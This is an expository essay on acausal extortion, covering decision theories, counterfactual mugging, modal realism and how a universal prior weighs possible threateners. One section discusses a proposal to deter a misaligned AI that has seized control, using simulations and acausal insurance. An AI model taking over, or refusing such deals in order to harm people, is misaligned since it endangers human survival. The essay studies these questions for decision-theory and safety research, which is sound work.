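# Extortion by merely possible agents and the weight of threateners in a prior

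## Threats from agents who may not exist: the argument and its terms

Acausal extortion is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. An agent that considers what other agents might exist can conclude, without receiving a threat, that some of them would harm it or things it values unless it did what they wanted. The problem is whether this conclusion gives the agent any reason to obey, and it is most puzzling when the threatening agents may not exist.

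Suppose an agent is deciding whether to engrave a certain string of digits on a metal plate. The plate is useless to the engraver, and making it would lower the engraver's utility by one unit. The engraver then realizes that there could be a powerful agent, perhaps in a region from which no signal can ever arrive, that wants such plates to exist wherever possible. This threatener could predict how others reason, and if it predicted a refusal, it would destroy something of great value to the engraver. The engraver has received no message from it and never will. Should the engraver make the plate anyway?

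The *target* is the agent that must decide, and the *threatener* is the agent that would do the harm. A is the action the threatener wants, here the engraving. A *merely possible agent* is a threatener that could have existed but, as far as the target knows, may not exist anywhere.

### Ordinary threats and acausal threats

An ordinary threat gives its target much more information. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of the conditions under which threats succeed, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value money in proportion to its amount. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob considers only this encounter and trusts that payment will stop her, he does better to pay whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she would press the button after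 a refusal, because a 10% chance of losing $10,000 is as bad as a certain loss of $1,000. He may still have reason to refuse when the chance is higher, since paying encourages other people to threaten him.

The same analysis defines extortion relative to a default. The extortionist threatens to leave the target worse off than it would otherwise have been unless the target gives it something, and carrying out the threat usually leaves the extortionist worse off too. The default is hard to define. One candidate is what the extortionist would have done if it had simply pursued its own utility. By that test, the plate case is extortion, provided the threatener would have had no use for the destruction apart from its effect on the target's choice.

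Bob knows that Alice exists and has heard her demand. He may also have seen what happened to others who refused her. The target of an *acausal threat* learns of it only by reasoning about the threatener, without any message or physical contact. The target has to work out that there is a threatener, what the threatener wants and what it would do, and the threatener has to predict the target's choice without observing it. The harm can still matter to the target in at least two ways. The threatener might damage things in its own region that the target cares about from afar. Or it might be a *simulator*, an agent that runs a computation containing a copy of the target or of the target's observations. The target may then be unable to tell whether it is the original or the copy within the threatener's reach.

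The best-known example dates from July 2010, when a user called Roko argued on the community blog Less Wrong that a future AI system built to serve human values might commit itself to punishing people who had known of risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, other users broadly rejected the argument, arguing that such an agent, once it existed, would gain nothing by spending resources on punishing past decisions.

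A simple model on the same page shows how a threat could work without a message. The target lives before the threatener but has the threatener's complete source code and is certain that it will one day exist. According to the code, the threatener will do things the target dislikes unless the target has left it a large sum of money. By reading the code, the target learns what a spoken threat would have told it. The model requires a threatener that considers more than the effects of its own actions. Otherwise, the threatener would treat the target's choice as already made and would not spend resources punishing it, and the target could see that in the code too.

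No human is close to being in this target's position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Less Wrong, wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth knew enough to set themselves up for such a threat, even if they tried. He added that a threatener would much prefer to have the target believe the threat without using resources to carry it out, so the target must know a great deal about the threatener to rule out a bluff. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post that one of Less Wrong's moderators wrote for distressed readers, argues that a person who vaguely imagines a powerful agent has not simulated it closely enough to make a specific, conditional deal with it. One commenter there accepted this for people but doubted that it would hold once advanced AI systems exist, since they might be able to do the modelling. The general argument is therefore best read as being about an idealised target that can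 predict far better than any person.

### Prior, measure and the evaluation of acts

A target that has never met a threatener has to estimate the danger from a *prior*, the probabilities an agent assigns to possible worlds before it considers its evidence. One much-discussed prior is the *universal prior*, which gives a hypothesis more weight the shorter the program that produces its predictions. The *description length* of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it, and each extra bit halves the weight.

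*Measure* is a broader term for a weighting that sets how much each world, or each observer within a world, counts. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written widely on decision theory, sets out several readings of such weights in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. They might be beliefs about which world is real or, if all possible worlds are real, beliefs about which of them one is in. They might also be degrees of reality, so that some worlds exist more than others, or measures of how much the agent cares about each world. Dai leaned towards the last reading because every choice of weights looks arbitrary, and an agent's values are allowed to be arbitrary. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* illustrates this reading with a biased coin. “The coin has a 90% chance of heads” then means that one cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands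 tails. For now, the choice of reading does not affect the arithmetic, because each reading gives a number by which to multiply a harm.

How the target should use those numbers depends on its decision theory:

- A causal decision theorist evaluates an act by the outcomes that the act would bring about.
- An evidential decision theorist evaluates an act by how good the news would be that one had performed it.
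- An updateless decision theorist evaluates a whole policy, a mapping from observations to actions, by how well it does across all possible world-histories as the prior weights them.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which causal and evidential reasoning lead to different choices. An agent and her psychological twin, in separate rooms, each choose whether to cooperate. They receive $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal theorist defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An evidential theorist cooperates, because her cooperation is excellent evidence that her twin will cooperate too. An acausal threat relies on the same kind of link between two separate reasoners.

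An *updateless agent* follows the policy that looks best from its prior, even after evidence shows which world it is in. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) suggests that every decision theory can be seen as a way of calculating the expected utility of decision rules, where some theories condition the calculation on the current observation and others do not. In its example, one box holds a thousand dollars, and a predictor that is right 99% of the time puts a million dollars in a second, transparent box only if it has predicted that the agent will take that box alone. Causal and evidential agents take both boxes when they see the million. The predictor foresees this, so they almost always find the transparent box empty. An updateless agent leaves the thousand dollars behind, so it usually finds the million. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes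 that in counterfactual mugging, a similar case, causal and evidential agents refuse a payment that they would have agreed to beforehand.

Dai first described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). His agent has preferences about how a collection of programs runs, each representing a world the agent might be in. When the agent observes something, it does not set the probabilities of programs that conflict with the observation to zero. It can ignore a program only if that program never runs the agent on this observation and is also logically independent of the agent's decision. If a threatener in one of these worlds accurately predicts the agent, what happens there depends on the agent's decision, so that world stays in the calculation however much evidence the agent has that it lives in a different one.

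### The five premises

The argument that the target has reason to obey can now be put as five claims.

1. An agent that does not exist, or that the target can never contact, can still bear on the target's choice.
2. A reasonable prior gives some weight to agents that would harm the target for refusing A.
3. The stakes are high enough to make up for the low weight.
4. The demands do not cancel, so threats against refusing A outweigh threats against performing it.
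5. The weight of the threateners does not depend on how the target would respond to them.

If all five conditions hold and A requires a small enough sacrifice, the target should perform A. The conditions do not mention plates or digits, so if the argument were sound, it would apply to any action that threateners on balance demanded.

### The net incentive

An act's expected utility, in the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if one performs the act. For each threatener, let

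- w be the weight that the target gives to that threatener;
- h be the harm, in units of the target's utility;
- r be the chance that the threatener does the harm if the target refuses A;
- k be the chance that it does the harm if the target performs A.

Refusing then carries an expected harm of w × h × r from that threatener, and performing A carries w × h × k. The *net incentive* D is the difference, summed over all threateners:

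D = Σ w × h × (r − k)

If performing A costs the target c, the target has reason to perform it only if D exceeds c.

A single threatener with a description length of 40 bits has weight w = 2^-40, a little less than one in a trillion. If the threatener is perfectly reliable, so that r = 1 and k = 0, and c = 1, then a threatened harm of one million gives D of about 0.0000009, and the target should ignore the threat. A harm of 10^13 gives D of about 9.1, and the target should obey. The threshold is a harm of 2^40, or about 1.1 × 10^12.

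The result is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. Adding ten bits to the description length while keeping the harm at 10^13 lowers D from 9.1 to about 0.009. Yudkowsky's point about bluffing applies to r. If the threatener would follow through only one time in ten, D is about 0.91, and there is no longer an incentive to obey. But a threatener can in principle restore that incentive by threatening greater harm, since the formula alone sets no upper limit on h.

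### Where the premises can fail

Premise 1, that absent agents can bear on the choice, depends heavily on the target's decision theory. For a causal theorist, r and k are the chances of harm that the act itself would produce. A target with no causal contact with the threatener cannot change those chances, so r equals k and D is zero whatever the stakes. The exception is a target that thinks it may be a copy inside the threatener's simulation, because its act would then affect the threatener. An evidential theorist can let r and k differ without any contact, since a refusal may be evidence that the threatener predicted one. But her weights reflect her evidence, so she gives no weight to a threatener she knows to exist nowhere. Only the updateless theorist keeps the prior's weight on a threatener after learning that the threatener's world is not her own. The report next tests this premise by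 comparing agents who do not exist with agents who exist elsewhere.

Premise 2 is that threateners have some weight. Two later parts of the argument test it. The first covers how a prior assigns weight to threateners in general, and the second covers how much of that weight goes to those who simulate the target. The relevant weight belongs to a narrow class, because a powerful agent adds to D only if it can predict the target, cares whether the target performs A, and would do the harm if the target refused.

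Premise 3 says that the stakes compensate for low weight, so it depends on whether very large harms outweigh tiny probabilities. The worked example multiplies harm by probability, but the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging is a standard reason to doubt that an agent should always do so. Whether measure is read as probability or as importance affects both premises 2 and 3. If w is how much the target cares about a world, a low weight may already reflect a judgement that what happens there matters little, and it is less clear that a larger harm should override that judgement.

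Premise 4, that the demands do not cancel, could fail because of a *counter-threat*, a threat to punish the action that another threatener demands. A threatener that forbids engraved plates has r = 0 and k = 1, so its term in the sum is negative. With the same weight and the same harm of 10^13, it contributes about −9.1, and D falls to zero. Rough symmetry is not enough to bring D to zero. If the counter-threatener takes one more bit to describe, its weight halves, D is about 4.5, and the target still has reason to obey. The discussion of threats and counter-threats covers how exact the cancellation has to be.

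The remaining premise, premise 5, is that the weight does not depend on the target's response, so the formula has a single w for both of the target's options. But a threatener that expects refusal has little to gain from threatening. If agents threaten only targets that would obey, the weight of threateners is zero for a target that refuses, so refusing carries no expected harm and the case for A disappears. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless theory, resist extortion in blackmail cases. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that the theory gives "insane recommendations" in such cases. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even for two agents that can simulate each other perfectly: the target's refusal might deter the threat, but it is equally plausible that the threatener verifiably commits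 to carrying it out and the target, predicting this, gives in. The last of the tests is how the target's response affects the number of threateners.

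## Agents who do not exist and agents who exist elsewhere

The engraver will never receive a message from the threatener, whether the threatener lives in an unreachable region or does not exist. The two situations look the same to the engraver, but refusing can lead to harm only if the threatener exists. That harm would happen in the unreachable region, and the engraver may care about what is there. According to Premise 1, the threatener can be relevant to the engraver's choice in both situations, and this claim needs a separate defence for each.

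### Where the harm would fall

A threatener in an unreachable region can damage whatever that region contains, but the damage matters to the target only if the target cares about things it will never see, as it does if it wants good outcomes wherever they occur. If the target cares only about its own future, and the region contains no copies that it regards as itself, h is zero even when the threatener is real and does exactly what the target feared. For evidential and updateless agents, distance alone does not defeat premise 1, since concern for distant places gives them something to lose.

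A threatener that does not exist anywhere cannot cause harm. So once an engraver who updates on evidence learns that the threatener does not exist, the net incentive of about 9.1 in the running example drops to zero, however large the threatened harm. The engraver can also conclude that it is not a copy inside that threatener's simulation.

However, a target can rarely know that a threatener does not exist. No signal could arrive from an unreachable region, so hearing nothing does not change the odds that a threatener is there. Evidence about physics can change them somewhat, since a small universe has less room for threateners than an infinite one. Usually, though, an agent that updates on its evidence still has some credence that the threatener exists, and has to use it. If the engraver's evidence cut the weight to a quarter of its prior value, the net incentive would still be about 2.3,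 which is more than the plate costs. Showing that the threatener probably does not exist is therefore a much weaker reply to the argument than showing that it does not exist.

An updateless agent cannot use even the stronger reply, because it still counts a disaster against a policy after ruling out the world where the disaster happens. This looks like a strange way to choose, and people find it attractive mainly because it seems to do better in one particular problem.

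### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagined an honest and reliable predictor called Omega. Omega tosses a fair coin, sees it land tails, and asks the agent for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent's answer has no other consequences.

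Before the toss, being an agent that would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while being one that would refuse is worth nothing. After the toss, the agent knows that the coin landed tails, so paying only loses $100. An agent that had known of the offer in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused Omega, but Nesov's agent hears about the game too late to do this. Causal and evidential agents therefore refuse. Updateless agents pay because, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, their decision can influence both the heads and tails branches.

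Nesov stipulated that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of quantum branches, and that the agent will never meet Omega again. This blocks the defence that paying is worthwhile because a version of the agent somewhere, perhaps in another quantum branch, collects the $10,000. For practical purposes nobody receives the money, so the agent pays $100 for the sake of somebody merely possible. Under the argument for obeying a non-existent threatener, the target would make the same kind of sacrifice.

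The usual defence of paying is that payers do better on average, but the average includes a branch that the agent knows it is not in, and an agent that does not already care about that branch has no reason to care about the average. A symmetric version of the problem avoids this objection. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other outcome. Payers gain $9,900 for certain and refusers gain nothing, so an agent that ignores what it would have done on the other outcome does worse in the actual world. But the symmetric version works only because the predictor and its money exist, and a threatener that exists nowhere cannot make the target worse off in the actual world.

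People differ in whether they intrinsically care about what happens in worlds that do not exist. In a discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024), Anthony DiGiovanni wrote that he intrinsically cares only about the real world. The standard reason to act otherwise, as he understands it, is a requirement that one's choices be consistent over time, and he sees no independent motivation for that requirement. Wei Dai replied that if there is only one real world and it is all one cares about, it is puzzling that one's earlier self would ever want to overrule one's later self, who knows strictly more about it. DiGiovanni answered that the two selves have different incentives because they know different things. A target that refuses to count non-existent threateners departs from updateless decision theory. Dai, who invented the theory, added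 that he no longer fully endorses it, although he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows.

If non-existent agents matter at all, the target has to consider all of them, including those who would reward a refusal. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed one such agent, a second predictor called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose someone starts with a probability p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. A fully updateless agent has to keep No-mega in the calculation even after meeting Omega.

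### Insurance that comes too late

In *Acausal trade*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) argued that an existing agent has nothing to gain from deals with agents who do not exist. He was considering a general bargain in which all possible agents, weighted by a prior over the values an agent might have, agree to promote one another's goals regardless of which of them exist. Armstrong thinks the reasons for joining only superficially resemble the reasons for abandoning causal decision theory.

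On his account, a causal agent changes itself when it expects to profit. If it expects to meet predictors like the one who fills boxes with money, it will earn more by rewriting itself into an agent that takes one box, provided that the predictor makes its prediction after learning of the rewrite. Similarly, an agent that thinks about counterfactual mugging before the coin lands should turn itself into an agent that pays. An agent that first considers the problem when Omega announces tails has no such motive, because it would gain nothing by changing.

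Armstrong tested this by replacing "the coin landed tails" with "17 × 19 = 323". Most people need a moment to confirm the product, and until then the agent is unsure whether it is in the branch that pays or the branch that receives. Armstrong thinks the agent should clearly do the multiplication rather than commit to paying beforehand. He says the same about any fact the agent can check quickly, such as a detail of a favourite book that takes a little thought to recall.

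Armstrong's other test concerns birth. Omega tells an agent with values V that there was an even chance that somebody else, with radically different and foolish values V′, would have been born in its place. The test is whether this gives the agent any reason to promote V′. Armstrong's answer is that "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each possible agent can produce 100 units of what it values, or give up 10 of them to produce 30 units of what the other would have valued. Judged by V before anyone is born, a deal in which both agree to make this trade is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60, compared with 50 without it. Judged by V after the agent is born, the deal is worth 90, compared with 100 without it. The agent could gain from the deal only by agreeing to it before it existed, which is impossible.

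His reasoning applies at least as strongly to threats. In the birth case, the agent could at least say that somebody with its values would have benefited if things had gone differently. An engraver who knows that the threatener exists nowhere gives up a unit of utility without making any existing person or thing safer.

Armstrong's argument settles the matter only if the test is whether an agent profits from where it now stands, and a committed updateless theorist rejects that test. Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, explained in the discussion under Matolcsi's post that he would pay in such cases because, when he imagines the alternatives, none is labelled as the real one, and not because of any earlier commitment. Armstrong's argument shows that an agent that has not always reasoned this way never acquires a reason to start where its own existence is concerned,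 but it does not show that an agent that always has is making a mistake.

That distinction leaves considerably fewer agents vulnerable. An agent that becomes updateless to profit in the future would naturally judge its policies by its beliefs at the time of the change, so threateners it had already ruled out would not count. Only an agent whose prior ignores everything it has ever learned would have to consider them again.

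Armstrong allowed for exceptions, such as a case where someone had simulated both possible agents before either existed and let them negotiate. Agreeing would have benefited the simulated agents, though never the real agent that has to keep the bargain, so an agent that cannot tell whether it is simulated may have reason to agree. In extortion, the corresponding case is a target that suspects it is a copy inside a threatener's prediction.

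A large network of existing agents might also enforce the bargain against anyone who ignored it, which could make joining profitable again. Such a network can be fragile because losing members also leads those who remain to contribute less, an effect Armstrong calls a double decrease. A target that obeyed because of the network would be responding to real enforcers, so the argument would not need the non-existent agent whose demand they enforced. The remaining exception is modal realism, the view that every possible world exists, which changes the problem enough to need separate treatment below.

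### The case for dealing with agents who turn out not to exist

Matolcsi proposed a trade with advanced AI systems. If humanity keeps control of them, it would later simulate worlds in which an AI has seized control, and reward the simulated AIs that spare the people there. An AI that seized control in reality could not be sure it was outside a simulation, so it would have some reason to spare people too. Several commenters recast the plan as mutual insurance between civilizations that succeed in controlling AI and civilizations that fail.

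Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the most concrete version. In it, civilizations that do not yet know how they will fare each agree to set aside at least a thousandth of their resources to rescue members that fail, provided those members would have kept the agreement themselves. He compared this to a selfish society in which everyone has a one-in-ten chance of becoming extremely rich. At age ten, each person could promise a millionth of any future fortune in exchange for excellent health insurance if the fortune never comes. Many people would accept, and the pool could easily cover the insurance. The deal is good when they make it, even for those who later become rich and have to pay.

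The partners in Greenblatt's pool mostly exist, on other planets or in other branches of the universe. James Faville, another commenter, extended the case to partners that do not exist. If a civilization fails to build an AI that shares its values, there may never be such an AI to keep the civilization's side of a bargain. Faville thought that other agents would often trade with that AI anyway, as long as it had some chance of existing according to a less informed prior, because they would have more potential partners and could pick the most attractive offers. Some of those partners would also want insurance badly enough to accept terms very favourable to the other side.

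A trader that deals with partners who may not exist will more often hand over resources and receive nothing, so its partners must compensate it for the risk. If a partner had a 15% chance of existing and the trader had to give up resources in the other 85% of cases, the partner would have to promise more than 85/15, or about 5.7, units for each unit it received. Omega offers the equivalent of a hundred to one at even odds, and Faville expected that partners would often offer enough. However, he noted that an agent seeking insurance against a bad outcome may prefer partners who exist, because it needs to receive the payout.

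Soares doubted that the insurance would be worth much. A competent civilization that thinks a little longer can discover that it is competent, and it then has no more reason to join the pool than a healthy non-smoker has to share insurance with a lifelong smoker who has an advanced tumour. Greenblatt replied that the smoker might have joined at the age of ten, before he started smoking. Soares compared this revised offer to a contract that becomes void if the customer reads the fine print. An agent asked to ignore a fact should work out how much knowing it is worth and accept only if the offer is worth more. Knowing a distant digit of pi may be worth little, but knowing a fact closely tied to the agent's own ability to reason is probably worth too much to give up.

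He also expected competition, because a successful civilization can find partners it can examine closely, and their offers will usually look better. Including partners who do not exist increases the competition, since there are many more of them bidding for the same resources. Another of his objections, that distant partners would find it hard to work out which civilizations really failed, bears on how much weight simulators deserve.

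Greenblatt did not think the plan relied on fooling anyone. He thought that even if most civilizations that looked equally competent failed, more than a thousandth would very probably succeed, which would be enough to rescue the rest. Faville added that the agent making the trade would be a civilization's AI successor, whose reasoning need not be tied to its makers' competence. Both sides had only rough guesses for the important quantities, and Soares conceded that his argument about the fine print was not conclusive.

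Soares expected some competent civilizations to pay agents elsewhere who had rescued branches of the civilizations' own history that went wrong, and he did not object in principle to paying for the sake of other branches. He disagreed with Greenblatt and Faville mostly about prices, selection and rival offers. All three therefore accepted more of premise 1 than Armstrong does, at least for trade.

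### From trades to threats

Suppose an updateless agent should trade with partners who do not exist. Turning counterfactual mugging into a threat helps test whether the agent should also give in to threateners who do not exist. Omega again asks for $100 on tails. On heads, it now destroys $10,000 of the agent's money if it predicts that the agent would have refused, and does nothing otherwise.

| Version and policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
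|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, agent pays | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Offer, agent refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Threat, agent pays | $0 | −$100 | −$50 |
| Threat, agent refuses | −$10,000 | $0 | −$5,000 |

In both versions, paying beats refusing by $4,950, so an updateless agent that takes Omega's behaviour as given will pay in both. Paying secures a gain in the first version and prevents a loss in the second, but this difference doesn't affect the calculation. To this extent, the case for trade carries over.

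The versions differ in whether the agent would want Omega to be there at all. With the offer, a payer expects to be $4,950 better off than if it had never encountered Omega. With the threat, it expects to be $50 worse off, and that is the best it can do. The agent therefore has a reason to be open to deals but not to threats, because obeying a threat can at most restore what it would have had anyway. Soares applied this test to Matolcsi's offer. He said that a certain kind of AI would regard the offer as technically a threat and ignore it, since the AI would have been better off without the offer and nobody would have had a reason to make the offer to an AI that refuses.

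Faville's reasons for trading with non-existent partners also do not apply to extortion. An agent benefits from a larger pool of trading partners because it can choose the best offers and turn down the rest, but a larger pool of threateners only adds demands, and the target cannot choose to face just the mildest ones. A threatener also does not compensate its target for the risk that the threatener does not exist.

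The cases also differ when no message arrives. Omega's victim pays only on tails, when asked. The engraver has the same evidence whether or not the threatener exists, so obeying as a policy means making the plate in every world that looks like this one, including all those without a threatener. The downside of making the plate counts in full, while the prior discounts the threatened harm to a tiny fraction of its size.

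None of this is enough to reject the threat outright. Even with the full loss counted, the net incentive is positive if the harm is large enough, provided that the threatener is a fixed feature of the prior and would act the same way whatever the target's policy. The target gains nothing from being open to threats, but this is mainly a reason to doubt that condition, which is premise 5. Matolcsi insisted that his own proposal offered AIs a benefit and involved no threats, but he agreed that he should not make a blanket commitment to acausal trade while it was unclear how to handle blackmail.

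### If every possible agent exists

The philosopher David Lewis defended modal realism, the view that every way a world could be is the way some world is. According to Lewis, other possible worlds are as concrete as this one but have no spatial, temporal or causal connection to it. He held that "actual" works like "here", so the inhabitants of each world are right to call their own world actual. If he was right, any threatener that could have existed does exist in some world, and no agent is merely possible in the sense of existing nowhere.

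Armstrong accepted that his argument fails if there are worlds in which we were never born and we care about what happens in them. We should then want to make deals with their inhabitants. This would be ordinary acausal trade, because he sees no philosophical distinction between another world and a causally disconnected part of our own. Even an agent that updates on all its evidence would then have to give the threatener some weight, since every possible threatener would exist somewhere.

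Armstrong's condition about caring is important here. On Lewis's account, nobody lives in more than one world. Other worlds contain the target's counterparts, who resemble the target to some degree. A threatener in another world can harm those counterparts but not the target, so a selfish target can ignore the threat. Lewis also did not think that modal realism obliges anyone to be impartial between worlds. Critics had objected that if every possible good and evil exists somewhere, no action can change the total, and morality loses its point. Lewis answered that ordinary moral concern is for the people of one's own world.

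Modal realism also causes trouble for the threat. If all possible worlds exist, they include worlds where the threatener does harm and worlds where it refrains, and the target's choice does not create or destroy any of them. An updateless theorist can reply that the target's decision procedure has a definite output, which every accurate predictor in every world must have predicted. If the procedure obeys, no possible world contains a threatener that correctly predicted its refusal. Threateners that do harm regardless of the prediction contribute equally to both options, so they do not affect the comparison. This reply seems adequate, but it requires a way of weighting the worlds, which modal realism alone does not provide.

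Modal realism can matter even to a target who is not sure it is true. If the engraver gives the view a 1% chance and is certain that the threatener does not exist if it is false, the net incentive of 9.1 falls to about 0.09, and the plate is not worth making. A large enough threatened harm would make it worth making. DiGiovanni was unpersuaded by arguments from a related view, associated with the physicist Max Tegmark, that every mathematical structure exists.

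### Threateners that logic rules out

Some threateners could not exist even if every possible world did. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaced Omega's coin with the question of whether the 10,000th digit of pi is even. We can similarly define a threatener that exists only if that digit is even. Before doing the calculation, the target might reasonably treat the two possibilities as equally likely. If the digit turns out to be odd, the threatener exists in no possible world. Should an updateless target still count the threat?

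*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gave a reason to answer yes. An AI has to write a program that will later face Omega's original offer, with a digit of pi in place of the coin. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. Writing a program that pays is therefore like accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers the two equally likely, the bet is excellent, so it should write a program that pays despite having proved that the digit is even. If agents ought to do what they would have programmed their successors to do, they should go on caring about worlds in which the digit is odd after learning that there are none. An updateless agent would then need a prior over mathematical statements as well as physical ones, and would have to keep it forever. The post called this conclusion "pretty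 startling", because it means accepting bargains on behalf of copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

One commenter there doubted that logical ignorance is special. If a fact is locked in a safe and the combination is the answer to a mathematical problem, ignorance of the fact and ignorance of the mathematics feel exactly alike. Another commenter replied that Omega's question may have no answer. Omega asks what the agent would have done after checking the digit and finding it even, but if the digit is odd, a competent check would have found it odd. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran into the same problem. It could score each mathematical theory by how many consistency requirements the theory satisfied, but had trouble when Omega had to evaluate what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different. One proposal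 in the 2012 discussion was to use whichever prediction has the shorter proof from the false assumption. One objection was that this could penalise an agent merely because the digit was easy to work out.

Soares described a more practical problem for a predictor that simply runs the agent. The agent can calculate the digit and pay only when the request contradicts it. If the digit is odd, Omega simulates a request that it would make only if the digit were even. The simulated agent notices the mismatch and pays, so the real one collects $10,000. If the digit is even, the request is genuine, and the agent refuses and keeps its $100. To defeat this strategy, a predictor has to find out what the agent would do without relying on the digit, which takes much more work than running the agent.

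A target can treat an impossible threatener in the same way, obeying only where it calculates that the situation cannot be real. The threatener would have to base its threat on a prediction that the target is systematically wrong about arithmetic. Armstrong's simpler advice about 17 × 19 is to do the calculation and ignore the threat if the answer rules it out. This seems right for any calculation the target can complete. A target that cannot complete it is in the same position as one facing an unreachable region, and has to give the threatener some weight because it does not know that the threatener is absent.

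## How a prior gives weight to threateners

According to Premise 2, a reasonable prior gives threateners some weight. The universal prior gives some weight to every program, so it gives some to any threatener that a program can describe. It is harder to determine how large that weight is and how much it depends on arbitrary choices in setting up the prior.

### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff introduced the prior in 1964 as a general method for predicting sequences of data. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, gives a compact version. Choose a programming language that can express any computation, and in which no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program. Each program P generates an endless sequence of bits, possibly with the help of random numbers, so it amounts to a hypothesis about what the data will look like. If P is |P| bits long, its prior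 probability is

2^-|P| / C

where C is the sum of 2^-|P| over all programs.

The condition about beginnings keeps that sum finite. If you flip a fair coin until the results spell out a complete program, the chance of getting a particular 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024. No run of flips can complete two different programs, because one would have to begin with the other, so the chances add up to at most one. C is the same for every program and cancels in comparisons, so people usually say that a program of n bits has a weight of about 2^-n. If several programs produce the same data, their weights are added, but the shortest ones normally contribute most of the total.

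### Counting the bits in a threat

The threatener in the running example had a description length of 40 bits. A realistic one would need far more, but small numbers make the accounting easier to follow. The 40 bits might divide up like this:

| Part of the description | What it has to specify | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| World | The laws and starting conditions of the threatener's world | 15 |
| Location | Where and when the threatener lives in that world | 12 |
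| Demand | What it wants, here plates engraved with digits | 8 |
| Target | Whose choices it responds to, here anyone able to engrave a plate | 5 |

Now suppose the threatener will accept only one particular string of six digits. There are a million such strings, so specifying one takes about 20 more bits (2^20 is 1,048,576). This lowers the weight from 2^-40 to 2^-60 and the net incentive from 9.1 to about 0.0000087, so both are about a million times smaller.

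If the threatener lives in the target's own universe and the target updates on its evidence, the 15 bits for the world cancel, because every hypothesis that fits the evidence has to describe that universe. The threatener's weight then depends on the other 25 bits. Whether the location should reduce this weight at all is also disputable, and depends on how one extends the prior from worlds to the things inside them.

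### The weight of some threatener and the weight of one demand

If one threatener could want a particular six-digit string, others could want each of the other strings. Suppose a million such threateners, one for each string, have a weight of 2^-60 each. Their combined weight is about 2^-40, the same as before anyone specified the digits. An engraver who considers only the claim that some threatener wants digits on a plate would conclude that the danger has not changed.

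The expected harm from all the threateners together is still about 9 units. But suppose the plate has room for only one string. If the engraver chooses 481937, it satisfies one threatener, and the other 999,999 do what they would have done if it had made no plate. For each of those, r and k are both 1, so its term in the net incentive is zero. The incentive to engrave 481937 is 0.0000087, however much weight the prior gives the whole class.

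Adding up weights is useful only across threateners that the same action would satisfy. If all million would accept any plate with digits on it, one plate satisfies them all and the net incentive is back to about 9. So the target needs to know the total weight of the threateners who would respond to a given action. An argument that threateners are bound to exist somewhere, perhaps because the universe is infinite, supports only the claim about the class, and the target cannot act on that claim until it knows what the members want.

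I have treated the million strings as equally hard to describe, but under the universal prior some have shorter descriptions than others. A string of six zeros has a shorter description than most. If three bits are enough to pick it out, the threatener that wants zeros has weight 2^-43 and the net incentive is about 1.14, slightly more than the plate costs. The engraver should then make a plate of zeros and ignore all the other demands. If four bits are needed, it should not make any plate. The number of bits needed depends on the programming language.

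### The choice of machine

A universal Turing machine is the formal counterpart of a programming language. It is an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer if it first reads a suitable translation program. If the translator from machine V to machine U is c bits long, anything with an n-bit description on V has a description of at most n + c bits on U. By this result, called the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes description lengths by at most a constant, which depends on the two machines but not on the thing described.

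Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that when Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that some program generates without randomness, the method's total number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's description length. Changing the universal Turing machine used to define the prior therefore changes the number of mistakes only by a constant, which is reassuring for prediction.

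A constant number of bits is still a constant factor in the weight, however, and a translator of 100 bits allows weights to differ by a factor of about 10^30. It is also easy to build a machine that favours a chosen threat. One such machine starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 0, it runs the world of the plate threatener, and if the bit is 1, it passes the rest of the program to an ordinary machine. This machine is still universal, and every other hypothesis loses only half its weight. But the threatener now has a weight of at least one half, and the net incentive to make the plate is about 5 × 10^12. The invariance theorem still holds, with a translator of one bit in one direction and a little over 40 bits in the other.

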